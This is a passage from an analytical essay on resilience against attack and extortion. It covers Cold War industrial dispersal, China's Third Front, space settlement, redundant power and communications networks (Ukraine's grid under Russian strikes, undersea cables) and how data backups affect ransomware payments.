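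The government chose a much smaller plan. Truman's *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion* (1951) left existing factories where they were, because much of their efficiency came from being close together and separating them might make "the remedy become worse than the ill." It directed tax relief, scarce building materials, emergency loans and defence contracts to new plants on dispersed sites. Local planners drew four-mile circles on maps to find areas with at least 200,000 residents or 16,000 workers in defence-related industries. They joined these areas into a target zone, and new plants had to be at least ten miles beyond its edge.

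By mid-1955, Galison reports, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for the tax relief. That figure doesn't show how much construction the policy moved, since cheap land, new roads and a housing shortage were already drawing Americans out of city centres. The clearest cases of deliberate dispersal were plants that the government sited itself. *Impact of Large Industries on Small Communities*, a planning report from the period, notes that the government chose Aiken, South Carolina, for its hydrogen bomb plant partly because the town was far from industrial centres and other atomic sites. The programme seems to have faded by the end of the decade. Ptak (2015) quotes a statement from a congressional hearing on civil defence for 1960 that "there is no active program of dispersion."

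The strongest case against general dispersal came from RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense*, Hitch and Capron (1952) estimated that if the United States spent everything it produced above current consumption on dispersal, it would have a new, dispersed economy by 1960, somewhat smaller than the existing one, and could do nothing else of importance in the meantime.

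They also doubted that dispersal would make the country much safer. If it dispersed only its cities or only its steel mills and refineries, the Soviet Union could bomb the other. Dispersal on its own only raised the number of bombs an enemy needed, and they expected bombs to become cheap and plentiful. It also gave air defences more areas to cover. A 25-megaton hydrogen bomb would collapse all housing within seven miles, and they expected any plants that survived on the outskirts of a bombed city to stand idle for lack of workers and utilities.

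Hitch and Capron preferred large stocks of finished military equipment, protected underground or by dispersal, because these would be useful whatever the enemy chose to bomb. They supported dispersal for bombers and other military forces, which were few enough to move at moderate cost. They also thought the government should stop resisting the drift to the suburbs, and even encourage it slightly. Their advice fits the arithmetic above. A bomber force deters an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate, so, unlike a city's inhabitants, it benefits fully from the falling chance of total loss.

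### China's Third Front

In April 1964 China's General Staff reported that most of the country's industry was in 14 large coastal cities, where bombers or nuclear weapons could easily reach it. Mao Zedong responded with the Third Front, a secret programme to build a second industrial base in the mountains of the interior. Meyskens argues in *Mao's Third Front* that Mao's colleagues fully accepted it only after the Gulf of Tonkin incident that August made war with the United States seem close. The state moved nearly 400 enterprises inland and mobilized about 15 million workers.

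Planners wanted sites that were "mountainous, dispersed and hidden," and these qualities made them poor places for industry, according to *China's security fears and the Cold War economy* (Batson, 2020). One bearing factory was 80 kilometres from the nearest city, and the water there proved to be contaminated, so lorries had to bring in drinking water for years. The target provinces' share of national investment rose from 30 per cent or less to about 50 per cent. A government review in 1984 found that only 48 per cent of the projects had succeeded.

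Scholars agree that the Third Front was very costly. Meyskens calculates that it cost more than the First Five Year Plan and the Great Leap Forward combined, counting only investment in construction. Naughton, in *The Third Front* (1988), judged that it did more far-reaching harm to China's economic development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution. Fan and Zou, in *Industrialization from scratch*, used the military criteria for choosing sites to separate the effect of the factories from the prior advantages of each place. They found, however, that areas with more Third Front industry developed faster after the market reforms of the 1980s, mainly because new private firms appeared there. This is consistent with Naughton's judgment, since a factory can help the area around it even if the same money would have produced more on the coast.

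No enemy attacked, so the Third Front was never tested as Germany's factories were. It is hard to tell whether the programme helped to deter an attack. Relations with the United States improved after Richard Nixon's visit in 1972, and planners soon gave the programme less priority. By 1985 Chinese newspapers were reporting that enterprises had begun to move back out of the mountains. China has recently revived parts of the idea, but Liang's *Is China looking to Mao Zedong’s ‘Third Front’* reports that the main motive now appears to be secure supply chains.

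### What thinner cities lose

All three governments found that scattered production was less efficient, and urban economists have since measured some of the reasons. Gilles Duranton and Diego Puga grouped the advantages of density into sharing, matching and learning. Firms in a large city can share a port or a specialist supplier that none of them could support alone. Employers and workers find better matches because each has more to choose from. People also pick up ideas and skills from those around them.

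Antonio Ciccone and Robert Hall estimated in *Productivity and the Density of Economic Activity* (1996) that doubling employment density in an American county raises output per worker by about 6 per cent. Part of such an effect may exist because skilled people choose to live in cities. Pierre-Philippe Combes, Duranton and Laurent Gobillon followed individual French workers in a 2008 study and found that allowing for differences in skill roughly halved the estimated effect of density on wages.

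These results allow a rough estimate of the output lost through dispersal. Making a city ten times less dense means halving its density a little more than three times. This would reduce output per worker by about 18 per cent at 6 per cent per doubling, or about 9 per cent at 3 per cent per doubling. Both figures extrapolate well beyond ordinary differences in density between places. They also leave out the cost of building the new towns and benefits such as cheaper housing, cleaner air and slower spread of disease. But the loss recurs every year, whether or not an attack comes. If dispersal would save the equivalent of three years' output in a war, a 9 per cent annual loss is worth bearing only if the chance of that war is above 3 per cent a year.

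Density also tends to return. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that most Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki, regained their former rank by size within about two decades. A government that wants people and firms to stay scattered has to keep paying them.

### Settlement beyond Earth

The physicist Stephen Hawking and SpaceX founder Elon Musk both argued that humanity should spread to other planets. One disaster could destroy a species that lives on a single planet, and a self-sustaining colony would give it a second site. In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), Musk proposed a city of about a million people on Mars, which he thought would take 40 to 100 years to become self-sufficient. So far, people have lived in space only in small groups that depend on supplies from Earth.

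How much a colony would help depends on which disasters are likely. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that natural causes together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential in the next century. He put the risk from all causes at 1 in 6, mostly from human activities such as engineering diseases and developing AI. A colony on Mars would survive an asteroid that hit Earth. But Ord pointed out that many other risks are correlated between planets. A passenger could carry a disease to Mars, and a war could involve both planets.

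Suppose that in a given century each planet has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its whole population, and that there is also a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that kills everyone on every settled planet. Humanity's risk of extinction is then 14.5 per cent with one planet and about 6 per cent with two, provided that settling the second leaves the shared risk unchanged. If settlement raised the shared risk to 15 per cent, the total risk with two planets would be nearly 16 per cent, which is higher than with one.

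Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that space settlement would create new dangers of this kind. One reason is that a civilization that can move heavy cargo between planets can also bombard them. An object moving at ten kilometres a second carries about 12 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so an attacker would have many to choose from.

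Deudney's other reasons are political. He expects separate worlds to diverge culturally and eventually biologically, with no common government to restrain them. A colony that no longer needed Earth could threaten Earth's biosphere without endangering its own survival, the same advantage Christiano feared an unaligned AI would have. Colonies could also oppress their own residents. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has warned that people who control a settlement's air supply would have extraordinary power over the residents. Deudney therefore recommends giving up colonization for the foreseeable future and using space to monitor Earth and support arms control.

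Milan Ćirković, replying in 2019 to a similar argument by Phil Torres about war between colonies, defended space colonization as humanity's only long-term option, since a species that stays on one planet will eventually die there. Robert Zubrin, an engineer who campaigns for Mars settlement, argues in *The Case for Space* (2019) that nations fight partly because they believe resources are limited, and that an open frontier would weaken this belief. Distance might also discourage war. Mars and Earth line up well for a journey only about every 26 months, and the trip takes most of a year with current rockets, so an invasion would be slow and easy to see coming. An asteroid on a collision course might also be visible years ahead, but the warning would help only if Earth could stop it.

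Ćirković and Deudney are partly arguing about different periods. The Sun will probably leave Earth habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so the case for leaving eventually does not require anyone to leave this century. In *A City on Mars* (2023), Kelly and Zach Weinersmith recommend waiting for better technology and law, then settling in large numbers. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott has argued against delay because societies may lose the ability or the will to send people into space, possibly within a few decades. The first decades of settlement would be the hardest to justify as insurance. A colony that still needed medicines and spare parts from Earth would not outlive it for long, and anyone able to stop the shipments could hold the colonists hostage.

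## Building spare capacity into power, communications and supply

Most city dwellers are in a milder version of the colonists' position. Someone on the fifteenth floor of a Kyiv block needs electricity for light, the lift, the water pumps and often heating. *'Kyiv is not ready for this'* (Doluda, 2026) describes residents who, as Russian attacks grew in the autumn of 2026, feared for heat, sewage and food supplies as well as power.

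This dependence lets an attacker hold many people hostage with little effort. A kidnapper has to capture and guard each person, but an army that can reach a few hundred substations can threaten everyone they supply. Households can store little electricity, so an attack harms them at once, and the attacker can threaten the same grid every winter to back a new demand. Sometimes the attacker needs to hit only one target. In August 2026, four glide bombs destroyed all the generating equipment at the plant that was Kherson's main source of heating, according to *Russia destroys all generating equipment at Kherson thermal power plant* (Myronyshena, 2026).

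The Kherson plant was a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops a whole service. Redundancy removes such points, since an enemy who destroys one power line does little harm if the others can carry its load.

### The arithmetic of spare lines

Suppose a city needs three power lines to meet its demand, and an attack has a 10 per cent chance of destroying each one. With five lines, the service fails only if the attack destroys at least three. If the losses are independent, the chance of that is about 0.9 per cent. The last column of the table adds a 5 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, such as the loss of a control room that all the lines share.

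| Lines built, three needed | Chance of failure if losses are independent | The same, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The first spare line is well worth its cost in either case. By the sixth line, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared control room, so another line barely reduces it. A city with five lines would do better to buy a second control room. If that halved the chance of a common-cause failure, the overall risk of failure would fall from 5.8 to 3.3 per cent.

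An intelligent enemy makes independence harder to achieve, because it will look for the place where all the lines meet. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, wrote in *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962) that a planner has to choose a form of redundancy in which the interference appears roughly independent for each added element. Only then can reliability grow exponentially as the number of elements steadily increases.

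In a long campaign, the speed of repair also matters. Suppose an enemy knocks out each line, on average, 12 days after it returns to service, and repairs take four days. Each line is then out of action a quarter of the time, and a city that needs three of its five lines is short of power about 10 per cent of the time. Halving the repair time to two days reduces that to about 2 per cent, provided the lines still fail independently.

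### Baran's network

*On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) examined how the US military could keep communicating after a nuclear attack. It compared centralized networks, in which every station connects to one exchange and a single bomb on that exchange stops the whole network, with a distributed mesh, in which each station connects to several neighbours and none is indispensable.

Baran measured redundancy against the smallest number of links that could connect all the stations. A hundred stations need at least 99 links, which is redundancy level one. Level three takes about 300 links, so each station has about six neighbours. He then simulated the random destruction of stations and measured the share of the original stations that survived and stayed connected to the largest group of survivors. If an attack destroys half the stations, that share can be at most 50 per cent.

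Networks with little redundancy broke into disconnected pieces under light attack. At a redundancy level of three or four, a station that survived the bombing had a very good chance of remaining in contact with the rest, so further links could add little. If half of all stations are destroyed, a survivor with two neighbours has a 25 per cent chance of losing both, while a survivor with six has a less than 2 per cent chance of losing them all. A 2015 summary of *On Distributed Communications Networks* notes that the survivability curves have sharp break-points, and that Baran also simulated 2,000 weapons fired at a network of 1,000 stations.

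To route messages through the mesh, Baran proposed dividing them into standard blocks, which each station would store briefly and pass on by whatever route was open. The internet moves data in much the same way.

A power grid benefits less from a mesh than a communications network does. A block of data can wait at a station or take a long detour, but electricity spreads over all the connected lines at once, and operators have to balance supply and demand second by second. When one line fails, its load moves to the others and may overload them in turn. A spare line therefore helps only if it can carry the extra load. The substations at its ends also cost much more than a telephone exchange.

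### Ukraine's power system under attack

Ukraine inherited a Soviet grid of large power stations and substations, with more capacity than the country needed after its industry shrank. Russia began attacking this grid systematically in October 2022. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2024 that Russia had occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity in the first two years of the war, and had damaged about half of its large substations. Attacks in the spring of 2024 removed roughly another 9 gigawatts (GW), about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Ukraine's winter demand peaked at about 18 GW.

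The winter of 2025–26 was the hardest of the war, with millions of people losing heat and power in freezing weather, as Culverwell (2026) reports in *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*. *乌克兰人开始抢购乡村老房子，只为熬过这个冬天* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, puts the national shortfall at up to 8 GW at its worst that winter and 4 to 5 GW between attacks. It forecasts shortfalls of at most 5 GW and 3 GW respectively this winter if key facilities escape serious damage. The expected improvement reflects a fall of 2 to 3 GW in demand as industry shrinks, which makes the grid easier to supply but no harder to destroy.

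On 3 November 2026 Russia attacked Ukraine with 289 drones, 17 ballistic missiles and 59 cruise missiles. The attack hit energy facilities in ten regions and stopped three thermal power stations owned by DTEK, the country's largest private energy company. By mid-November more than 203,000 families around Kyiv and almost 700,000 nationwide had no power (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*). Later that month outages in some places lasted 16 hours a day (LB.ua, 2026, *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування*).

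#### Concrete around transformers

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that the electricity can travel long distances and then enter local networks. Ukraine protects its large transformers in stages. Wire cages filled with stones or sand stop fragments, and reinforced concrete structures stop most drones. Stopping a missile takes far heavier construction.

The energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, told parliament in October 2026 that 235 transformers had the second level of protection, and that a ballistic missile had hit only one protected piece of equipment in six months. He said that without the structures, repairs would take months at the current rate of attack. *Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September* (Shakhova, 2026) reports these figures and puts the total damage at more than 800 pieces of equipment in over 350 attacks.

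The single hit in six months may show little about the concrete's strength, because Russia may have mostly avoided attacking it. Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament's energy committee, said in an interview summarized in *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026) that Russian forces leave the concrete alone and aim jet-powered drones at transformers protected only by sand-filled cages. The concrete structures have probably saved the equipment inside them, but the total damage to the grid depends on how many targets remain outside.

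Nahorniak counted 84 substations belonging to the state grid operator, Ukrenergo, each with two, three or more large transformers, and said that only a third of those transformers had concrete protection. If most sites have two or three, fewer than a hundred transformers are protected, so the minister's figure of 235 presumably includes equipment of other types or owners. Only three of the 84 substations have underground buildings for their relay equipment, which detects faults and disconnects damaged sections.

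Delay and possible corruption explain part of the gap. *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (Dunina, 2026) reports that builders in the Kyiv region had finished none of 26 planned shelters for energy equipment, a programme worth 1.8 billion hryvnias (about $38 million, or $1.5 million a shelter). A large transformer costs several million dollars and can take years to replace, so a finished shelter would be good value even if it saved its transformer only once.

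Nobody can put a roof over thousands of kilometres of power lines. Russian drones have also been hitting pylons, and Kurylenko (2026), in *Повністю захистити ЛЕП неможливо*, argues for a grid that recovers easily. Crews can replace a pylon fairly quickly, so transformers are the weak point.

#### Small generators and imports

Small generators limit the damage one missile can do. Tim McDonnell, an energy journalist, said on Columbia Energy Exchange's *Energy's Role in Ukraine Peace Talks* that a single strike on a coal plant can take two gigawatts off the system, which is impossible with a solar farm. In October 2026 the Ukrainian government approved terms for a loan of about $20 million to the state company Ukrnafta for four gas-engine projects in the west of the country. The projects will add around 60 megawatts in total, at about $330,000 a megawatt. Covering a three-gigawatt shortfall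 at that price would cost about $1 billion and take 50 such packages. That sum is modest by the standards of the war, but the engines also need sites, crews, grid connections and gas.

Imports have helped on a larger scale. Ukraine joined the continental European grid in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion, and from December 2024 it could import up to 2.1 GW, a limit that grid operators have since raised slightly. That would cover more than a quarter of last winter's worst shortfall, and it comes from power stations that Russia cannot bomb without attacking another country. But the electricity still has to cross substations in western Ukraine. LB.ua reported that Russia tried and failed to cut imports and shut down the nuclear plants in a mass attack in November. The attack still caused enough damage that western regions needed scheduled outages too. The Ternopil region was most at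 risk because it has no generation of its own.

An intact power plant can be of little use if the network around it is damaged, so spare generation does not protect a city that lacks spare connections to the generators. Nuclear plants supply more than half of Ukraine's electricity. During the attacks of early November, operators reduced nuclear output because of damage to the surrounding networks, as LB.ua reported in *АЕС під прицілом* (2026). Nahorniak said that Russia had shifted its attacks from power stations to transmission because it knew that Ukraine could generate enough electricity.

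#### Repairs and reserves

Much of the equipment that Russia hits returns to service. Of the roughly 800 pieces damaged in September and October, Ukraine lost about 350 completely, according to ForUA's *Російські атаки пошкодили понад 800 одиниць обладнання на енергооб'єктах* (2026). Repairs around Kyiv took about four days in November, while strikes continued. An opinion article in The Kyiv Independent describes 15,000 energy workers repeatedly repairing equipment that Russia then destroys again. Each repair also takes crews and spare parts that the next one will need.

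The grid can therefore fail when nobody is attacking it. PRIO's *'Energy truce' could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal* reports that Ukraine had a major blackout at the end of January 2026, during a brief pause in strikes on energy, because its badly degraded grid broke down. A healthy grid has enough spare components to keep running when it loses a large one, but after years of damage the spares are already in use, so an ordinary fault can cause a blackout that once required a missile strike.

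Cities have added their own reserves. In October, Kyiv was building six backup boiler plants and preparing emergency water supplies (NV, *Kyiv builds six backup boiler plants as Ukraine prepares for winter emergencies*, 2026). If they are ready in time, these reserves keep a power cut from leading to burst pipes and evacuation. Ukraine's winter resilience plans were only 47 per cent complete at the start of September (Helme, *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system*, 2026).

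### Undersea cables

Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. The industry usually estimates 150 to 200 cable faults a year, mostly from fishing gear and anchors. Operators are used to rerouting traffic, so losing one cable may barely disrupt service in a country with many.

Damage to undersea cables in the Baltic Sea has tested spare communications capacity several times. In November 2024 two cables broke within about a day of each other, one between Lithuania and Sweden and one between Finland and Germany. Emile Aben of RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, measured internet paths between the affected countries. Delays increased on roughly a fifth to a third of the paths, but almost no data was lost. A repair ship fixed the cable to Germany ten days after the break. On 31 December 2025 Finland seized a cargo ship, the Fitburg, on suspicion of damaging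 a cable to Estonia. The cable's owner, Elisa, said that its customers' service continued normally.

Places with one or two cables fare much worse. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, the country waited about five weeks for a repair. In February 2023 ships cut both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands within a week of each other, and about 14,000 residents had to rely on a slow microwave link for some 50 days.

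Having several cables helps less if they run through the same waters. In March 2024 a suspected underwater landslide off Ivory Coast broke four at once and disrupted the internet in about a dozen African countries. Many of the cables between Europe and Asia pass through the Red Sea. After three broke there in early 2024, permits and fighting around Yemen delayed repairs for months. More cables broke near Jeddah in September 2025, and Microsoft warned that its cloud customers might see delays while it rerouted traffic. Routes around Africa or overland are longer and cost more, but they avoid the Red Sea's dangers.

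Satellites can replace only a small part of what cables carry. They provide 0.37 per cent of American international capacity, according to an often-quoted figure based on data from the US communications regulator. That figure predates most of today's large satellite networks, so the share has probably grown. Even a small fraction of capacity is valuable for emergency calls, payments and government messages. An island that ranks these uses in advance can lose most of its capacity and still function.

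To repair a cable, a ship has to collect spare cable, sail to the fault, haul up both broken ends, splice in a new piece and lower the cable again. *The Cloud Under the Sea*, an article by Josh Dzieza in The Verge (2024), counted 77 cable ships worldwide, only 22 of them designated for repair. Those 22 are enough for accidents scattered over a year, but if an attacker cut four cables in one region and a single ship needed ten days for each, the last would be out for 40 days.

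### What the copies still share

Most of Ukraine's small new generators burn gas from a pipeline network that Russia also attacks. By August 2026 Russia had struck the facilities of the state gas company, Naftogaz, 293 times that year. Ukraine had about 14.6 billion cubic metres of gas in storage at the end of that month, but Huxiu notes that low pipeline pressure or a strike could still cut off users at the far end of the network. A hundred gas engines on one pipeline can all fail together, like the five lines that share a control room. Diesel generators run out of fuel after a few days without deliveries, and solar panels with batteries produce little in winter. Because these sources fail for different reasons, a mixture is safer than the same capacity in any one of them.

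Software can disable many sites at once without damaging any of them. In December 2015 hackers entered the systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, switched off about 30 substations and cut power to some 225,000 customers. They also corrupted devices that operators used to control the substations remotely, so crews drove out and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The manual controls served as a backup that the attackers could not reach. In February 2022, as Russia invaded, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the KA-SAT satellite network. Operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, but the turbines kept generating.

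Large parts are scarce because manufacturers build them to order. A big transformer can weigh more than 200 tonnes, and many fit only certain sites. In 2024 a US government advisory council reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers. A utility can keep a few spares for accidents, but a campaign that destroys dozens of transformers would use them up, and other countries are also waiting for new ones. Standard designs would help, since one spare could then serve many substations. Large undersea power cables have the same problem. On Christmas Day 2024 a ship's anchor damaged Estlink 2, a 650-megawatt link between Finland and Estonia, together with several data cables. The data cables were working again within weeks, but Estlink 2 didn't return to service until the following June.

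Manufacturers can sometimes improvise spare capacity. In February 1997 a fire destroyed the plant that made nearly all of Toyota's brake-pressure valves. Toyota had only hours of stock, and its assembly lines stopped within days. Dozens of suppliers, including a maker of sewing machines, began producing the valves on general-purpose tools, and car production was close to normal about a week later. They could do this because they had flexible machines and engineers who knew one another. Nobody can improvise a 200-tonne transformer this way, and stocks of food, medicine and seed pose different problems.

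### Limiting damage and resisting demands

Good evidence shows that spare capacity limits damage. Data traffic took other routes when Baltic cables broke, and imports kept part of Ukraine supplied. It is much harder to establish whether redundancy has made any government less willing to concede.

Russia appears to think that the grid still gives it leverage. *Putin puts a price on Trump's Ukraine energy truce* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026) reports that Russia asked the United States for sanctions relief in talks about a truce on energy attacks. A senior Ukrainian defence official said that Moscow was trying to do as much damage as possible before negotiations. Publicly, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the energy sector Kyiv's "Achilles' heel" and saw no point in a truce limited to it. According to *Kremlin rejects energy truce and 60-day election pause* (NV, 2026), the Institute for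 the Study of War, an American research group, judged that the Kremlin refused the truce to keep up the pressure before winter. If redundancy had reduced Ukraine's exposure to almost nothing, Russia would have had little to offer in exchange for sanctions relief. A model with a single defender also leaves out Washington, which would have had to grant that relief.

Ukraine has not accepted Russia's main terms after four winters of attacks. Territory was still the chief obstacle to a peace agreement in September 2026, according to ifeng's *日耗1.9亿美元，乌克兰如何过冬？* (2026). Generators and concrete may have helped Ukraine hold out, but governments with far less protection have done so too. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of twentieth-century air campaigns, found that punishing civilians rarely produced concessions. In 1991 American-led bombing destroyed most of Iraq's generating capacity,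 but Iraq left Kuwait only after a ground offensive. Serbia accepted NATO's terms over Kosovo in June 1999, a few weeks after strikes had blacked out much of the country, but historians disagree about how much the blackouts mattered.

Distrust is another explanation. Vladimir Putin agreed in March 2025 to halt energy attacks for thirty days, but this produced no lasting truce, and Atalan (2026) notes in *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* that such pauses have repeatedly broken down. When Donald Trump announced an energy ceasefire in October 2026, Ukraine reported strikes on a power plant and other facilities within a day, according to CBS News' *Ukraine's Zelenskyy says it's "increasingly evident that Russia is unwilling to accept an energy ceasefire"* (2026). This record implies a high *b* in the exposure formula, which makes a concession a poor choice however fragile the grid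 is.

Ukraine also has a counterthreat in its strikes on Russian oil refineries. Kyiv wants guarantees before giving up this means of pressure, as Abramovych explains in *«Енергетичне перемир'я». Наскільки це реально і чи можуть санкції США стати гарантією*. If Russia does agree to a lasting truce, its own petrol shortages may explain the decision better than Ukraine's concrete defences.

The effect of redundancy on Kyiv's terms is hard to isolate because foreign aid, air defence and the front line have all been changing along with its spare capacity. Clear evidence would be terms that hardened as spare capacity grew and softened as it shrank, with everything else unchanged. The cable breaks are even weaker evidence about bargaining, because nobody publicly attached a demand to them.

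## Data backups and the evidence from ransomware

Police forces and security firms have recorded thousands of decisions by ransomware victims to pay or refuse. These records make ransomware the best-measured test of whether backups weaken extortion.

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that they cannot be read without a key that the attackers offer to sell. Most attackers get into a network with a deceptive email or a stolen password. They spread to other machines, look for backups to delete, and often copy sensitive files before encrypting the originals. By the time the victim reads the ransom note, the attack has succeeded and the damage will last unless somebody reverses it, so both *s* and *w* in the exposure formula are close to 1. Exposure then depends on the size of the loss, the share that the victim can restore, and the chance that the attackers take the money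 without supplying a working key.

### The most a victim should pay

Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, modelled ransomware as a two-stage game. In the first stage, organizations choose how much effort to put into backups, while an attacker chooses how hard to attack and what ransom to demand. In the second, some organizations fall victim and decide whether to pay.

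The paper uses *b* for backup effort, which mainly represents how often an organization copies its files (this *b* is unrelated to the one in the exposure formula). Copying four times as often cuts the average loss of recent work to a quarter. If *L* is the loss from missing data at one unit of effort, a victim who refuses to pay loses L/b, so paying makes sense only if the ransom is at most L/b. If *L* is $1,000,000 and *b* is 4, that limit is $250,000. In the exposure formula, these backups restore 75 per cent of the loss.

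A victim who expects a small ransom has little reason to raise *b*. Suppose each unit of backup effort costs $10,000 a year, accidents such as disk failures cost $160,000 divided by *b*, and the yearly chance of a ransomware attack is 20 per cent. An organization that considers only accidents does best at *b* = 4, spending $40,000 on backups and losing $40,000 to accidents. If it also plans to refuse every ransom, it does best at *b* = 6, with a total expected cost of $120,000. But if it expects a ransom of $150,000, it can stay at 4, as it would if ransomware did not exist, and pay when attacked, for a total expected cost of only $110,000. With these invented figures, extra backups become worthwhile only when the expected ransom exceeds $200,000.

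The attacker's best demand in turn depends on the backups. Organizations at *b* = 4 would pay up to $250,000, but a demand that high would lead them to raise *b* to 6. At 6 they would pay at most about $167,000, and a demand that low would lead them to return to 4. Laszka and colleagues found that this kind of cycle left their model without a stable outcome for some parameter values. They also modeled procrastination, and found that organizations backed up less than was best for the group even when they took full account of future losses.

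Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, modelled a victim who cannot tell whether the attacker will supply a key and an attacker who does not know what the files are worth. They concluded that a backup does not always benefit the victim, because it may cost too much.

### Deterring attacks on everyone

If enough organizations have good backups, attackers may earn too little to cover their costs. Suppose 100 organizations face the choice above, 20 of them fall victim each year, and the attacker's campaign costs $4 million. At *b* = 4, the attacker can collect 20 ransoms of $250,000, or $5 million. At *b* = 6, it can collect at most $3.3 million, so it does not attack. Each organization then spends about $87,000 a year on backups and accidents, compared with $130,000 when it also had to expect ransoms.

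However, any one organization could now save nearly $7,000 a year by returning to *b* = 4. If a few did so, the attacker would still stay away, but once more than 80 did, a single ransom demand of $250,000 would become profitable. Laszka and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations. When backups were very cheap, organizations deterred the attacker without coordinating. At somewhat higher costs, each organization spent less on them and the attacks returned, although all would have been better off maintaining their backups. At still higher costs, deterrence was not worth the expense even for a coordinated group.

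Deterrence would require a very low payment rate. In *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, Galinkin (2021) estimated that an attack cost $4,200 and that ransoms averaged between $170,404 and $312,493. Since 54 per cent of attacks succeeded in encrypting data, he calculated that the share of victims who paid, among those whose data was encrypted, would have to fall to between 2.5 and 4.6 per cent for attackers to stop making a profit.

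Some of Galinkin's cost figures date from 2017, but recent payments far exceed them. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) covers incidents handled in the third quarter of 2026 by the company, which advises victims and negotiates with attackers. Nearly 80 per cent ended without a payment. The payments averaged about $1.03 million, so attackers collected roughly $200,000 per incident, including those in which they received nothing. That figure leaves out failed attacks, but it is a large return even if an attack now costs ten times Galinkin's estimate.

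Falling payment rates have not yet reduced the number of attacks. Trent (2026) reports in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* that the analysis firm Chainalysis traced about $820 million of ransomware payments in 2025, 8 per cent less than the year before, while the number of attacks that ransomware groups claimed rose by about 50 per cent. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by nearly 40 per cent, though groups may exaggerate their claims.

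### Evidence from Dutch cases

The best evidence on individual victims comes from the Netherlands. *Ransomware Economics*, a 2023 study by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, combined four years of police reports with records from a company that helps victims recover. It found 481 successful attacks on organizations. In the 430 cases with known payment outcomes, 121 victims (28 per cent) had paid. The median payment was €35,000, but a few very large payments raised the average to €431,002.

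| State of the backups | Paid | Did not pay | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 76 | 27% |
| Existed, but nothing recoverable | 45 | 33 | 58% |
| Partly recoverable | 24 | 63 | 28% |
| Fully recoverable | 13 | 109 | 11% |

Ransomware victims with broken backups paid the ransom more than twice as often as those with no backups. Meurs and colleagues suggest that organizations with valuable data are more likely both to make backups and to pay to recover lost files.

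They then ran a regression on the 382 cases with complete data. It treated payment as two decisions, whether to pay and how much, and adjusted for revenue, insurance, data theft, the year and the source of the record. A University of Twente press release reports that organizations with recoverable backups were up to 27.4 times less likely to pay. That number is an odds ratio comparing them with victims who had no backups. The paper does not print it, but it follows from the regression coefficient of −3.31 for fully recoverable backups, since e^3.31 is 27.4.

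Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A victim with a 27 per cent chance of paying has odds of 0.37. Dividing those odds by 27.4 gives 0.0135, or a chance of about 1.3 per cent, which is 20 times lower. The estimate of 27.4 is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 to 90. In the raw figures, victims with full backups paid only about 2.5 times less often than those with none. The size of the adjustment suggests that victims with working backups were otherwise more likely to pay. No regression can rule out the opposite bias. For instance, organizations with working backups may have had better technical staff, who would have helped them recover anyway.

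Data theft had no significant effect on whether victims paid, but those who did pay paid much more when their data had been stolen. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 5.5 times and the body gives it as 4.4 times. The coefficient of 1.49 supports 4.4. Victims with a working backup were less likely to pay, but backups had no significant effect on the amount paid.

### Negotiating with a backup

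*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) follows the same 481 attacks through six stages: whether the attacker was willing to negotiate, whether the victim replied, whether the attacker offered a discount, how large it was, whether the victim paid, and what happened afterwards. Attackers were more willing to negotiate with victims who had backups of any kind, perhaps because those victims held more valuable data. But victims with fully recoverable backups were less likely to reply, to receive a discount or to pay. The researchers had expected these victims to receive more discounts, but many seem to have had no reason to start bargaining.

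In the later analysis, broken or partly recoverable backups had no significant effect on payment compared with having none. The earlier regression had found that partial backups cut the odds of paying by more than half. The results may differ because the later analysis also adjusted for whether the victim negotiated, which removed any effect backups had on payment by keeping victims out of negotiations.

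Victims paid more often after a high opening demand followed by a discount than after a low, fixed demand, which seems to conflict with Laszka's ceiling. The researchers attribute this to selection, since attackers reserve negotiation for victims who seem able and willing to pay. In 237 negotiation transcripts they also studied, a higher opening demand lowered the odds of payment once they controlled for the number of messages and the size of the discount.

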